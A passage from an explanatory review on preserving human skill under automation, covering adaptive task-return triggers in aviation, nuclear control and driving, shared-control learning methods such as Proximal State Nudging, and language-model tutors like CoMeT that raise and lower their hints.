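Whoever sets the schedule also has to decide how long a turn should last. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), another Navy report, tested ten-minute turns with 24 people who were not pilots. They did three tasks at once: tracking, watching gauges and managing fuel. Three groups of six each had a different task automated. In each of four sessions, these groups did everything by hand for ten minutes, had their one task automated for ten, and then took it back for ten. The other six people had no automation.

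While the machine did one task, people did better at the others, though this advantage faded as they became more practised. When the task was returned to them, they did it about as well as before. But with only six people in each group, a small decline could easily have gone undetected. Ten minutes is also too short a time to forget how to use a joystick, so we can't infer from these results how well people would perform after ten months of automation.

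The researchers also planted small irregularities in the automated task and later asked people how many they had seen. People reported about 40%. The researchers took this as a sign that people were supervising the automation as required, but people still missed more than half of the irregularities.

A system can also switch control much faster, sometimes by accident. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995) describes how this happens. High workload triggers the automation, workload drops, and the system returns the task. Picking the task up again raises the workload, so the automation comes back on. The system then keeps switching between manual and automatic control, and the pilot may turn it off.

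Scallen and colleagues had six pilots, who averaged 3,708 flying hours, do a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots also watched gauges and managed fuel by hand throughout. They tracked more accurately when their turns lasted 15 seconds than when they lasted 60. Accuracy in the first 15 seconds of a turn did not depend on the turn's length, so the extra error must have come later in the longer turns, perhaps as pilots looked away to manage the fuel.

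Scallen and colleagues concluded that excessively short cycles disrupt performance. The tracking scores do not support this, since pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, but a study of six pilots is too small to settle the question.

How much of the task fits into a turn matters more for keeping a skill. Fifteen seconds is enough to hold a marker on target, but not to work out why a pressure reading looks wrong. Bainbridge's operators needed more than ten minutes just to get a feel for the process, so a ten-minute turn may be too short for a task that depends on knowing what has been happening.

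### Critical events and poor performance

An event trigger changes how work is divided between the operator and the automation when something specific happens, such as an alarm or a sudden increase in the number of targets on a radar screen. This makes the change easy to fit into existing procedures. The main weakness, according to the 1991 Navy report, is that the change happens whether or not the event overloads the pilot.

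An event can also make a system return a task. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a control system that can run normal plant operations automatically. According to O'Hara and Higgins, it switches to manual control if it detects an abnormal condition or a major change such as an emergency shutdown. This safety rule stops automation from acting in conditions its designers may not have planned for. But it is a very poor source of practice, because such events are rare and return the task in just the situation Bainbridge warned about. A plant with this trigger needs another one so that the emergency isn't the operator's first manual run in months.

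A performance trigger directs practice to the people who seem to need it. In the 1996 experiment, participants who monitored the engine well enough avoided the extra work of taking it over. However, the system can act only after performance has dropped.

This method may also have very little to measure. In the 1996 experiment, the automation failed often enough to give each person a score within 40 minutes. A real system might run for months without a fault, and the 1991 Navy report warns that operators of highly automated systems may respond too rarely for the method to be practical. Planting harmless test faults would help, but would only measure whether people notice them. Scallen and colleagues raise another difficulty for combat aircraft, where much of the pilot's job is to respond to the unexpected and nobody can specify a good response in advance.

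Performance triggers also seem to be unpopular. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation, found that they produced the smallest and least consistent gains of the triggers compared. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes increased perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety, and suggests that operators can experience these triggers as a reprimand. Operators who get a task back because they missed a fault might also feel reprimanded.

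Any trigger with a threshold can also switch back and forth if the measurement hovers around that threshold, which O'Hara and Higgins compare to a "chattering" alarm. Taylor and colleagues (2013) suggested waiting briefly to see whether a change lasts before acting on it. Another remedy is to use a separate threshold for each direction of switching, with a gap between them, as in Salden's geometry tutor.

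### Physiological signals

Brain activity and heart rate keep providing data even when the operator has nothing to do. The best-known system of this kind computes an engagement index from the strength of the EEG signal in three frequency bands:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta).

A higher index is supposed to mean that the person is more engaged. The system can then counteract changes in engagement by automating a task when the index is high and returning it when the index is low. It is one of the few adaptive systems designed to return work to someone whose attention may be drifting.

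Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, tested EEG-controlled switching on a tracking task with 36 people. In earlier tests, people might have done better simply because the task kept switching, regardless of their brain signals. Prinzel therefore used a yoked control group, in which each person got the same sequence of switches as someone in the EEG group, but their own brain activity had no effect on it. If only frequent switching mattered, both groups should have done equally well. Another control group got switches in a random order.

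The EEG group made smaller tracking errors than either control group and reported lower workload. That is good evidence that the timing of the switches mattered, not just their number.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did not find the same advantage in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. They gave 40 students two other tasks alongside a tracking task that switched with either their own EEG or somebody else's. Switching by their own EEG had no significant effect on performance, but it improved situation awareness among students whom a questionnaire had identified as prone to complacency about automation. This benefit appeared only in that subgroup, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Three of Bailey's co-authors had been on Prinzel's dissertation committee, so unfamiliarity with the system probably doesn't explain the different result.

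Better sensors may not solve the problem, as Vogl (2026) explains in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*. The same reading can come from high workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor, and even a correct reading does not show that changing the automation will help. Vogl cites a comparison in which heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did, but were not better in every respect. O'Hara and Higgins add that these signals can change very quickly, and that it is uncertain how well the equipment would work in a control room.

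The engagement index is even more limited as a measure of skill. A low index may show that a pilot is bored, but not that the pilot has forgotten a procedure. An operator who has not done the task for a year would never set off this trigger while alert and fully engaged.

### The operator's own choice

Adaptable automation, in which the operator chooses the level of automation, avoids surprises and lets people pick a safe moment to take a task back, which a schedule can't do. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012) in which students supervising several unmanned vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level than when their performance determined it, but also reported a higher workload.

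The extra workload of requesting automation can outweigh the benefit of choosing when to use it. In their second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds at a time. These students managed their resources worse than yoked partners who got the same switches without asking, and they found the work harder. But a student who wanted a minute of relief had to press the button six times, so the results may reflect the short interval more than the effects of choice in general.

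Combining triggers may work better than using just one. Li and colleagues (2013), also in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, had students operate a simulated robot arm whose level of automation could change on command or when performance changed, and the students could override the automatic changes. They performed better and had less workload with this combination than with either trigger alone or with fixed automation.

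These experiments test whether people call for help at the right time, but keeping a skill depends on whether they take work back when they don't have to. Bailey and colleagues cite research in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could automate, and Bainbridge's night-shift workers switched to manual without being asked. But hardly any of Casner's airline pilots ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director. People may be much keener on manual control when the task is new or the night shift is long than after fifteen years on the same aircraft.

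Even willing operators may not know what to practise. Self-ratings of knowledge are unreliable, and people will probably choose tasks they enjoy or already do well, so it makes sense to split the decision. A schedule could set how much manual work each person does in a month, the operator could choose when to do it, and a workload limit could rule out busy periods. Each part covers a weakness in the others, but none of the experiments described here tested the combination.

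### Whether a return also preserves skill

The 1996 experiment was about attention, and it was far too short for anybody to lose a skill. Later research has hardly touched the question of skill. These are the average effects that Johnson found, in standard deviations, with positive numbers in favour of adaptive automation:

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
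| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |

The table has no row for skill because none of the 35 studies measured long-term retention. Only two had participants do the task by hand after using the automation. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive automation and those who had used fixed automation. The other suggested a slight decline in manual performance after adaptive automation, apparently because the machine had handled the critical parts. Johnson's closing sentence nevertheless lists "safeguarding skills" among the benefits of well-designed adaptive automation, which the paper's own results do not support.

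The other averages also call for some caution. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check which comparisons went into each number. The meta-analysis also pools comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with no automation. As O'Hara and Higgins point out, an adaptive system may beat manual work just because it contains automation.

This probably explains why the two reviews disagree about workload. Johnson reports a large reduction. O'Hara and Higgins found mixed results and concluded that adaptive automation is likely to involve less work than manual control but more than fixed automation. An operator who currently has fixed automation should therefore expect a task return to add work, as intended.

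O'Hara and Higgins are more careful about skill in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, which examined whether adaptive automation helps operators detect and recover from failures, including by maintaining their manual skills. They found very limited evidence and gave the idea only tentative support. That support came from the 1996 experiment, which did not measure manual skill. Most of the studies in the review used students and simple desktop simulations. A student who learned a task an hour ago has very little skill to preserve, so even a perfect experiment of this kind could not show whether returning a task preserves an expert's skill.

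One study in the review did measure manual performance after automation failed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) had students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with different amounts of help with faults. The researchers found some evidence that people lost control skills, but only at the highest level of help, where the system carried out the repair once the person approved it. People who received a diagnosis or a recommendation and did the repair themselves did not show this loss.

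That suggests an alternative to returning tasks, in which the operator always keeps the part that needs practice and the machine does the rest. It also suggests that clicking "approve" is poor practice for doing the work.

The designers of the NuScale nuclear plant intended to use both methods when O'Hara and Higgins visited them in 2016. Automation would run the start-up in stages, and operators would check each stage before starting the next. When the reactor's boron concentration needed changing, the system would recommend an action that the operator could accept, modify or reject. These arrangements keep operators informed, but operators mostly approve actions rather than carry them out. NuScale therefore also planned for operators to do some normally automated tasks by hand from time to time to prevent skill loss.

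### Manual flying on ordinary flights

Commercial aviation has the best-known policy of this kind. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automatic flight systems could leave pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. The alert, which O'Hara and Higgins quote, encourages airlines to include manual flying in ordinary passenger flights as well as in training.

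The alert also addresses the conflict between reducing pilots' workload and keeping them in practice. It suggests flying by hand when workload is low and using the automation when workload is high. It recommends against manual flying in high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. It also notes that pilots on long flights with extra crew may get few chances to practise. In effect, airline policy provides for manual flying, and pilots choose when to do it as workload allows.

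The policy encourages manual flying but sets no minimum number of hand-flown approaches. Casner's study, published a year after the alert, gives a rough idea of pilots' habits at the time, but it does not show whether pilots followed the advice. Its sample of 16 pilots from one aircraft type also cannot represent the whole industry. In 2016, the agency's Office of Inspector General recommended closer oversight of problems linked to cockpit automation, so it evidently considered the matter unresolved.

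The safety limits also restrict what pilots can practise. When Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, in turbulence. According to the official report, the crew made excessive control inputs and probably never understood that they had only lost their airspeed information. All 228 people on board died. A pilot who follows the 2013 alert will fly by hand at lower altitude, on a quiet day, with working instruments. That is useful practice, but it doesn't cover the handling or the diagnosis that the Flight 447 crew needed.

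Hand control was the skill Casner's pilots retained best. A pilot who steers by hand while the flight computer navigates gets no practice at navigating. To practise navigating, the pilot would have to work out the aircraft's position and the next step before checking the computer's answer. An airline can schedule this on an ordinary flight without switching anything off, but it needs a simulator to practise instrument failures, because nobody should disable the airspeed readings with passengers on board.

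## Keeping results safe while the person practises

People who take back a task practise on real work that others depend on, so their mistakes can do harm, unlike mistakes in a simulator. They will often make more mistakes than the machine and will nearly always take longer. Suppose an office writes 1,000 reports a month, and the machine gets 1% of them wrong while the staff get 5% wrong. If the machine writes them all, the expected number of reports with errors is 10. If the staff write 100 and the machine writes the other 900 (*p* = 0.9), the expected number rises to 9 + 5 = 14. At half an hour each, those 100 reports also take 50 hours of staff time.

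Handing over control adds a further risk, because the person may not yet know what is going on. A designer can reduce these risks by choosing suitable cases, checking the finished work, preparing the person for the handover and providing a quick way out. In tasks such as driving, the machine can also keep acting alongside the person, though this can interfere with learning.

### Choosing cases and checking the work

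The simplest safeguard is to return cases in which a mistake would do little harm. The best cases for practice are difficult ones that leave time to correct a mistake, because people who get only easy cases rehearse what they can already do. A lawyer can practise on a difficult contract if nobody will sign it for a fortnight, but even a routine dose calculation is a bad choice if a nurse is waiting to give the injection.

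If there is time, the machine can check the work before it goes out. The person should commit to an answer first, because seeing the machine's answer early would turn the exercise into reviewing. In the office example, a check that catches 80% of the staff's mistakes leaves one faulty report among the 100, the same rate as if the machine had done the work. If the machine's error rate is *e*ₘ and the person's is *e*ₚ, the check has to catch at least 1 − *e*ₘ/*e*ₚ of the person's errors to keep practice from reducing accuracy.

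The check has to catch a larger share of the staff's mistakes as the machine improves. If the machine made only one error in 1,000 reports, the check would have to catch 98% of them. A machine might manage that by redoing the task and comparing the two answers, but somebody still has to decide which answer is right when they differ. People may also take less care if they know their work will be checked.

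Some mistakes do harm before a check can catch them, so there also needs to be a quick way to take a returned task away from the person. Driving instructors have a second brake pedal for this reason. The operator should be able to hand the task back at once, and a supervisor or the machine should be able to take it, since a person in trouble may be the last to notice. If handing back is too easy, people may do it whenever the work gets awkward. Recording each handback helps, because someone who gives up at the same step every time probably needs to practise that step in a simulator.

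### Regaining the picture

Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process, and drivers seem to need something similar. *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control* (van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies, which switched control instantly, found that drivers need time to stabilise the car after they take over. Van Dintel's team explored a gradual transfer instead, in which the driver and the automation share the steering for a while.

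Another possibility is to keep operators thinking about the task before they get it back. *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) tested this with eight staff and students at Delft University of Technology, none of them professional air traffic controllers. The participants supervised a fully automated system in simulated airspace and answered a yes-or-no question roughly every 100 seconds. Some questions were mostly about the present, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy one. Others looked ahead, such as whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped, and the participants had to control the traffic by hand.

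When participants took over after 29 minutes of supervision, they reported a smaller jump in workload if they had been asked about what would happen next. They did not control the traffic any better, but the test may have been too easy to show a difference, since nobody let two aircraft get closer than the permitted five nautical miles. Every participant was asked questions of some kind, so the experiment cannot show that asking questions is better than not asking any. Kim and colleagues doubt that their tool suits working controllers, because it distracts them and gives them no practice at controlling traffic. They suggest using it in training. It might also suit a planned task return, where a few questions just before the handover would distract people only briefly, but they did not test that.

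### Announcing the change and asking for consent

When one pilot hands control of an aircraft to another, they say aloud who has it. A machine that returns a task can do the same and add the reason, for example that the operator has not done this task for a month. It can also ask first and let the operator refuse.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested related features. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flying hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation: watching warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a marker on target and managing fuel. A computer model estimated their workload from what the tasks required at each moment. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system moved to automate a task, and when it fell below a lower limit,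 the system moved to give one back. Because this trigger responds to overload and underload, the experiment did not test returning work for practice.

Each aviator did four ten-minute blocks. In two, the system only suggested a change by colouring a switch red or green, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other two, the system made the change itself and the aviator could not reverse it. In one block of each kind, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to ask the aviator what was happening, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

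| Average result | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
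| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The aviators understood the situation better and did much better on the radio task when they had made the changes themselves. This supports asking for consent, but one of the questions about understanding was which tasks had recently been automated, and people who had made the changes would find that easier to remember. They were also significantly worse at noticing the current state when they had made the changes, and the report's advice to prefer voluntary handoffs doesn't account for this.

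When handoffs were voluntary, the aviators spent less time looking at the fuel task while the machine was doing it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-founded trust, although trust questionnaires showed no reliable difference. They may be right, but in Griffiths's air traffic experiment, people whose trust had risen sometimes responded more slowly to the next failure, so looking less is not clearly an advantage.

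The report's averages contradict its conclusions about the panel. It recommends hiding the panel by default, on the grounds that showing it raised workload, harmed multitasking and made people worse at anticipating events. But on average, aviators anticipated events much better and multitasked more efficiently with the panel, and their own workload ratings hardly differed. Either the table of averages or the summary has some results backwards, so this experiment is a poor reason to hide the panel from operators.

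One sentence explaining why a task is coming back takes only a moment to read, while a panel of live readings is one more thing to watch. By the report's figures, the automation was also in use only about 6% to 15% of the time, so these aviators were already doing most of the work. Somebody who has not done a task for months will probably need more warning. The experiment measured workload, awareness, trust and task scores within ten-minute blocks, and did not test whether either kind of handoff helps people keep a skill.

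### Sharing control, and losing track of who did what

A learner driver who turns the wheel too far may leave the road before anyone can announce a handover or check the work. The safeguards described so far mostly belong to traded control, in which only the person or the machine has the task at a time. In shared control, both act on the same task at once. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate the two approaches in terms of the pitfalls of automation.

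A common form of shared control blends the two inputs. If α is the machine's share, the car steers by

α × (machine's steering) + (1 − α) × (driver's steering).

Suppose a bend calls for 10 degrees on the wheel and a learner turns it 30. With α = 0.8, the car gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 degrees and takes the bend a little tightly. Because the car stays on the road, 30 degrees must seem about right to the learner. Without help, the same movement would send the car off the inside of the bend. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) say in *Proximal State Nudging* that useful assistance can fail to teach partly because people credit a good result to their own wrong input.

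Experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of events, suggest that people easily make this mistake. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned it away. The dot responded to the keys after 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 seconds. With the two longer delays, the students made more mistakes, so the computer ignored more of their commands. Yet they said they had more control in these trials than when the computer acted on every press.

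Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found something similar with 60 adults who tracked a moving target with a joystick while the computer secretly reduced their error by various amounts. People felt more in control with help than without it, and the feeling began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90% of the error. Telling people about the help may not solve the problem. Ueda and colleagues cite another experiment in which assistance increased the sense of control even though participants knew about it.

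*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes a conflicting result from Coyle and colleagues, who had a computer help people point a mouse at a target. Mild help left people's sense of agency intact, but medium and strong help reduced it. The findings may differ because Coyle's team inferred agency from how people judged the time between a click and a tone, while Wen's and Ueda's teams asked people directly.

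Help that people notice can also do harm. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that a system that often overrides its user can produce learned helplessness and erode the user's skills, a particular concern in rehabilitation. The agency experiments did not measure learning, so it is plausible but unproven that feeling in control leads people to learn the wrong lesson. A cautious designer could still make each correction visible, perhaps by showing learners afterwards where their own steering would have taken the car.

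### Letting small mistakes stand

One way to limit hidden corrections is to correct less. In *Fake It till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2019) proposed Stochastic Q Bumpers, a method that aims to support performance while letting people learn. It relies on the Q-value of each action, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and then making the best choice at every later step.

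The program lets the learner's action stand if its Q-value is within a set threshold of the best available action's. Otherwise, the program may substitute the best action, and it becomes more likely to do so as the gap grows. If the best action is worth 100 and the threshold is 10, an action worth 95 always goes through, while one worth 40 is three times as likely to be replaced as one worth 80. Learners therefore experience the results of their small mistakes, and the program usually prevents the disastrous ones.

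Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with a high level of support in several domains, including a complex flight control task. However, the method needs accurate Q-values, which are feasible to supply for a simple game but much harder to supply for real driving. Chance might also confuse a human learner, who would see the same mistake corrected on one attempt and not on the next.

### Proximal State Nudging

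Srivastava's team designed Proximal State Nudging to work without Q-values. It estimates which situations a learner can gain most from, steers the learner towards them, and then reduces the machine's share of control. The name refers to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

The method starts by comparing how well learners do from a given state, such as a car's position, angle and speed, with help and without it. The difference, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is φ. If a state is easy, learners do well either way and φ is low. If it is hopeless, they do badly either way and φ is low again. The program then considers several short paths ahead. It scores each one half on its average φ and half on how well it serves the task itself, and takes the first step along the best path. Finally, it adjusts the machine's share:

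α′ = α(1 − φ).

With α = 0.8 and φ = 0.75, the share falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The learner who turns the wheel 30 degrees in a 10-degree bend now gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 degrees and quickly finds out that 30 is too much.

The machine withdraws its help where that help was making the most difference, which can be where the learner most needs protection. The other half of the score should keep the learner away from the worst states, but it is a compromise. The estimate may also fail to screen out states that are too hard. If an expert system has 80% of the control, the assisted attempt will go well almost anywhere, so a situation far beyond the learner can get a high φ. φ also measures how much help improves the result today, which is only a stand-in for how much the learner will improve.

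Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on software learners in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. After 300 attempts, learners trained with it landed better on their own than learners trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule, with ordinary blending or with no help. They also crashed far less during training than learners without help. The program updated φ every 30 attempts, so the help changed as the learners improved.

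### The two driving studies

The researchers then ran two studies with people in a driving simulator, one on racing and one on parallel parking. Each had 30 participants, mostly university students, split evenly between nudging, ordinary blending with α = 0.8, and practice without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after practice. The researchers did not test Bragg and Brunskill's method, because both tasks were too complex for them to train the expert system it requires.

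In the racing study, participants practised for two laps of a simulated two-mile track. The nudging group's unaided lap times improved about five times as much as the blending group's. But the group that practised without help improved its lap times significantly more than the nudging group. This counts heavily against nudging, because the researchers had told everyone to drive as fast as possible. The nudging group did improve more than the unassisted group in smoothness and in how closely it followed an expert's line. Both assisted groups also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as the unassisted group.

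Srivastava and colleagues suggest that drivers who practised alone fixated on their lap times and neglected other aspects of good driving. If so, a racing instructor might be happy with that in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, but on a real track the collisions could easily matter more than the lost time.

In the parking study, participants made four practice attempts at parking in a 13-metre gap between two cars. Nudging led to larger average improvements in parking time and collisions than either alternative. The strong effects came mainly from a test with an unfamiliar starting angle, where the nudged group improved more than seven times as much as the blending group. That is encouraging because real parking spaces vary, but the sevenfold figure doesn't apply to the familiar angles. A ratio can also be large because the smaller number is close to zero, so it is a poor guide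 to how well people ended up parking.

During practice, the nudging group had less than 60% as many collisions as people practising alone, but ordinary blending was safer still. Nudging did not remove the conflict between learning and safety in either study, but it looks like a reasonable compromise between blending and no help.

The studies also don't show which part of the method produced the gains, because neither had a group that used ordinary blending at a lower share, say α = 0.3. Giving learners more control, even without nudging, could explain some or all of the advantage over blending. Each group had only ten people, so even the significant differences need to be replicated.

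The version used with people was less adaptive than the software one. The researchers estimated φ beforehand from other novices, using 50 demonstrations for racing and 272 attempts by 17 drivers for parking, and kept the estimates fixed. The estimate for a place on the track could depend on the driver's speed, but it did not change as the driver improved. The studies therefore did not test fading in response to a learner's progress, which the method would need over a longer course of training.

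Each experiment lasted about an hour and had no retention test. Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies and suggest extending the idea to tasks such as coding. Their title refers to reducing skill atrophy, but the participants were practising an unfamiliar task. Nobody has yet tested the method with experienced drivers who have left most of the steering to a machine for a year.

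## Language-model tutors that raise and lower their help

The algebra tutors could check each answer, and the driving simulators could measure every turn of the wheel. A tutor built on a language model usually has only the learner's messages, and a learner who writes "ok, got it" may understand, be bored or want to be left alone. Most developers of such tutors have worked on the simpler problem of stopping the model from handing over answers.

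A tutor that always withholds answers does not fade its help, so it gives a stuck beginner too little and keeps questioning someone who could already work alone. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, point out that most language-model tutors fix the kind of help in advance. CodeHelp withholds the solution and CodeAid withholds runnable code, regardless of how the student is doing. A tutor by Sun and colleagues releases the answer once a student shows understanding, but it does not give more help after a failure. Hou's team cites only one earlier language-model tutor that adjusts its help in both directions within a conversation, by scoring each contribution against a rubric.

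Withholding help can also drive students away. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students turned off the restrictions when they could, and another in which pupils whose tutor only asked questions did the minimum at first and later refused to do even that. In a third study, students rated a questioning tutor as less helpful than direct help, and it produced no learning gain.

### Why training for helpfulness gets in the way

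Developers train language models to be helpful, which mostly means doing what the user asks. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* that this conflicts with scaffolding, because a model without special training or instructions will usually give the answer at once. Training probably makes this worse, because in much of it raters compare possible replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A student stuck on an equation would probably rather get the solution than a question about factorising. If the question does help, the benefit appears in an exam weeks later, too late to affect the ratings.

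Developers can write instructions that tell the model to ask questions first. OpenAI built the first version of ChatGPT's study mode this way and acknowledged in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that it would behave inconsistently and make some mistakes. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. According to Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, Google's team decided that better prompts were not enough and developed LearnLM, a family of models trained for teaching.

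Such training can work well for single messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM and approved the vast majority of its draft messages unchanged. This suggests that a model can write a good tutoring message, but it doesn't show that the model can tell when a student no longer needs one. To learn fading, a model would have to give a hint to one student and withhold it from another who sent the same words.

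A program can remove separate steps from a worked example, but a language model's support is spread through the whole conversation because the model adapts every reply to what the user has just written. This makes it hard to judge what to withdraw, or when, which Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) call the "fading problem" in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*. They suggest removing prompts according to the student's speed and accuracy on past tasks, but they did not test this.

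### Students who do not answer the tutor's question

A tutor can apply the contingent shift rule only when it has a student's attempt to judge. Neagu's team examined how often students make one. They had GPT-5-mini rate every turn in more than 9,000 chats from nine datasets for "uptake", meaning how far the student went along with the tutor's questions and suggestions. A score of 1 means the student followed the tutor's lead throughout, and −1 means the student ignored it and set the direction.

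| Source of the chats | Average uptake in each dataset |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks for AI tutors | 0.59, 0.75, 0.76, 0.80 |
| Chatbots in real use, designed to scaffold | 0.30, 0.36, 0.68 |
| Chatbots in real use, not designed to scaffold | −0.07, −0.02 |

Developers use the benchmarks to judge tutors, but some or all of the students in three of the four were simulated. Almost any rule for adjusting help looks workable when a simulated student answers every question. Real students can ignore the question and ask again for the answer, and no human tutor is there to think them rude or slow. The one high score among the real chatbots, 0.68, comes from a collection that its makers had filtered to show effective use.

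The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks mostly contain school mathematics, while most real deployments were at universities, and the two human raters agreed with only 79% of the uptake scores they checked. The averages for the scaffolding chatbots are also above zero, so these students followed the tutor more often than they overrode it. Neagu and colleagues add that ignoring the tutor can be sensible, such as when a student has been stuck for hours and needs a direct answer. Still, a tutor that counts every ignored question as a failure, or every new message as a success, will often adjust its help in the wrong direction.

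### How CoMeT adjusts its help

Hou's team built CoMeT, a chat system that teaches introductory Python programming, as an attempt to apply the contingent shift rule. Before anyone uses it, the designers list the decisions that each program depends on. One task is a bus-fare calculator in which adults pay $1.40, plus $0.30 at peak times, which are "before 9am or from 5pm onwards". The learner has to notice that 9:00 itself needs a decision.

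Suppose a learner types "write the program for me". CoMeT does not refuse, but it asks about this decision first:

1. The first prompt names the decision, whether 9:00 is peak or off-peak, and points the learner to the words "before 9am".
2. If the learner replies "just write it", the second prompt narrows the question. Is 9:00 before 9:00?
3. If that fails, the third prompt works through a similar case. A shop delivers free on orders above $50, so a $50 order pays for delivery. What does the same reasoning imply for 9:00?
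4. If the learner still does not use the help, CoMeT makes this one decision, explains that "before 9am" excludes 9:00, and builds on that basis. An adult travelling at 9:00 pays $1.40.

If the learner had answered "no, so it's off-peak" after the second prompt, CoMeT would have marked that decision as done and moved on to the next one, such as which fare a 13-year-old pays. It would have started again from the lightest prompt, whereas QUADRATIC reduced its help by only one level after a correct move.

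CoMeT keeps two records, one of the decisions that the learner has settled and one of the current strength of help, *r*. After each message, it updates *r* as follows:

- If the learner used the last prompt, *r* goes back to 1.
- If the learner did not use it, *r* rises by 1.
- If the learner asked something the tutor can simply answer, it answers, and *r* stays the same.

Because the records are separate, a learner who makes progress on a decision without settling it still gets lighter help next time. Requests for a hint and for the finished program count toward the same total, so a learner can't restart the sequence by switching from one to the other.

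The hardest part is judging whether the learner used the help. CoMeT first checks the learner's message for wording that the designers specified in advance. If it finds none, a language model classifies the message with a one-word answer, and if that answer is unclear, CoMeT counts any long enough message as success. The length rule avoids giving more help to someone who is working, but it also counts a long message about the wrong thing as success.

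The paper describes three prompts before CoMeT gives way, but some of the instructions in its appendix have it give way after two. Also, two of the four decisions listed for the bus-fare task cannot change any fare. Subtracting the $0.20 card discount before or after adding the peak charge gives the same total, and a rule for fares below zero would never apply because the lowest possible fare is $0.40. A learner could therefore get three increasingly detailed prompts about a decision that doesn't affect the result.

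Hou's team calls the return to the lightest prompt "fading", but it is contingent help. The records cover one phase of one task, so the published rule would treat someone's fiftieth program like their first. CoMeT also never withdraws the lightest prompt, which points out a decision the learner needs to make. About three in five of the prompts that learners used were first prompts, which suggests that many people could settle a decision once the tutor had pointed it out. Without the tutor, they would have to notice for themselves that 9:00 was a problem.

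### Three tutors compared

Hou's team compared CoMeT with two other tutors in a study of 131 adults, about a fifth of whom had never used Python. Each person did three Python tasks, one with each tutor, in varied order. The unrestricted tutor answered questions and wrote code on request. The question-only tutor asked questions and made no decisions for the learner unless a safety rule applied. This rule, which CoMeT shared, let the tutor make a decision for learners who said they were giving up or who made no progress in a set number of rounds. All three tutors ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

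| Average result | Unrestricted | Question-only | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions where the learner asked the tutor to build | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions where the tutor gave up the "full answer" | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Sessions where the tutor put its own work in the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Complete programs in the chat per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
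| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Effort spent on the approach (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

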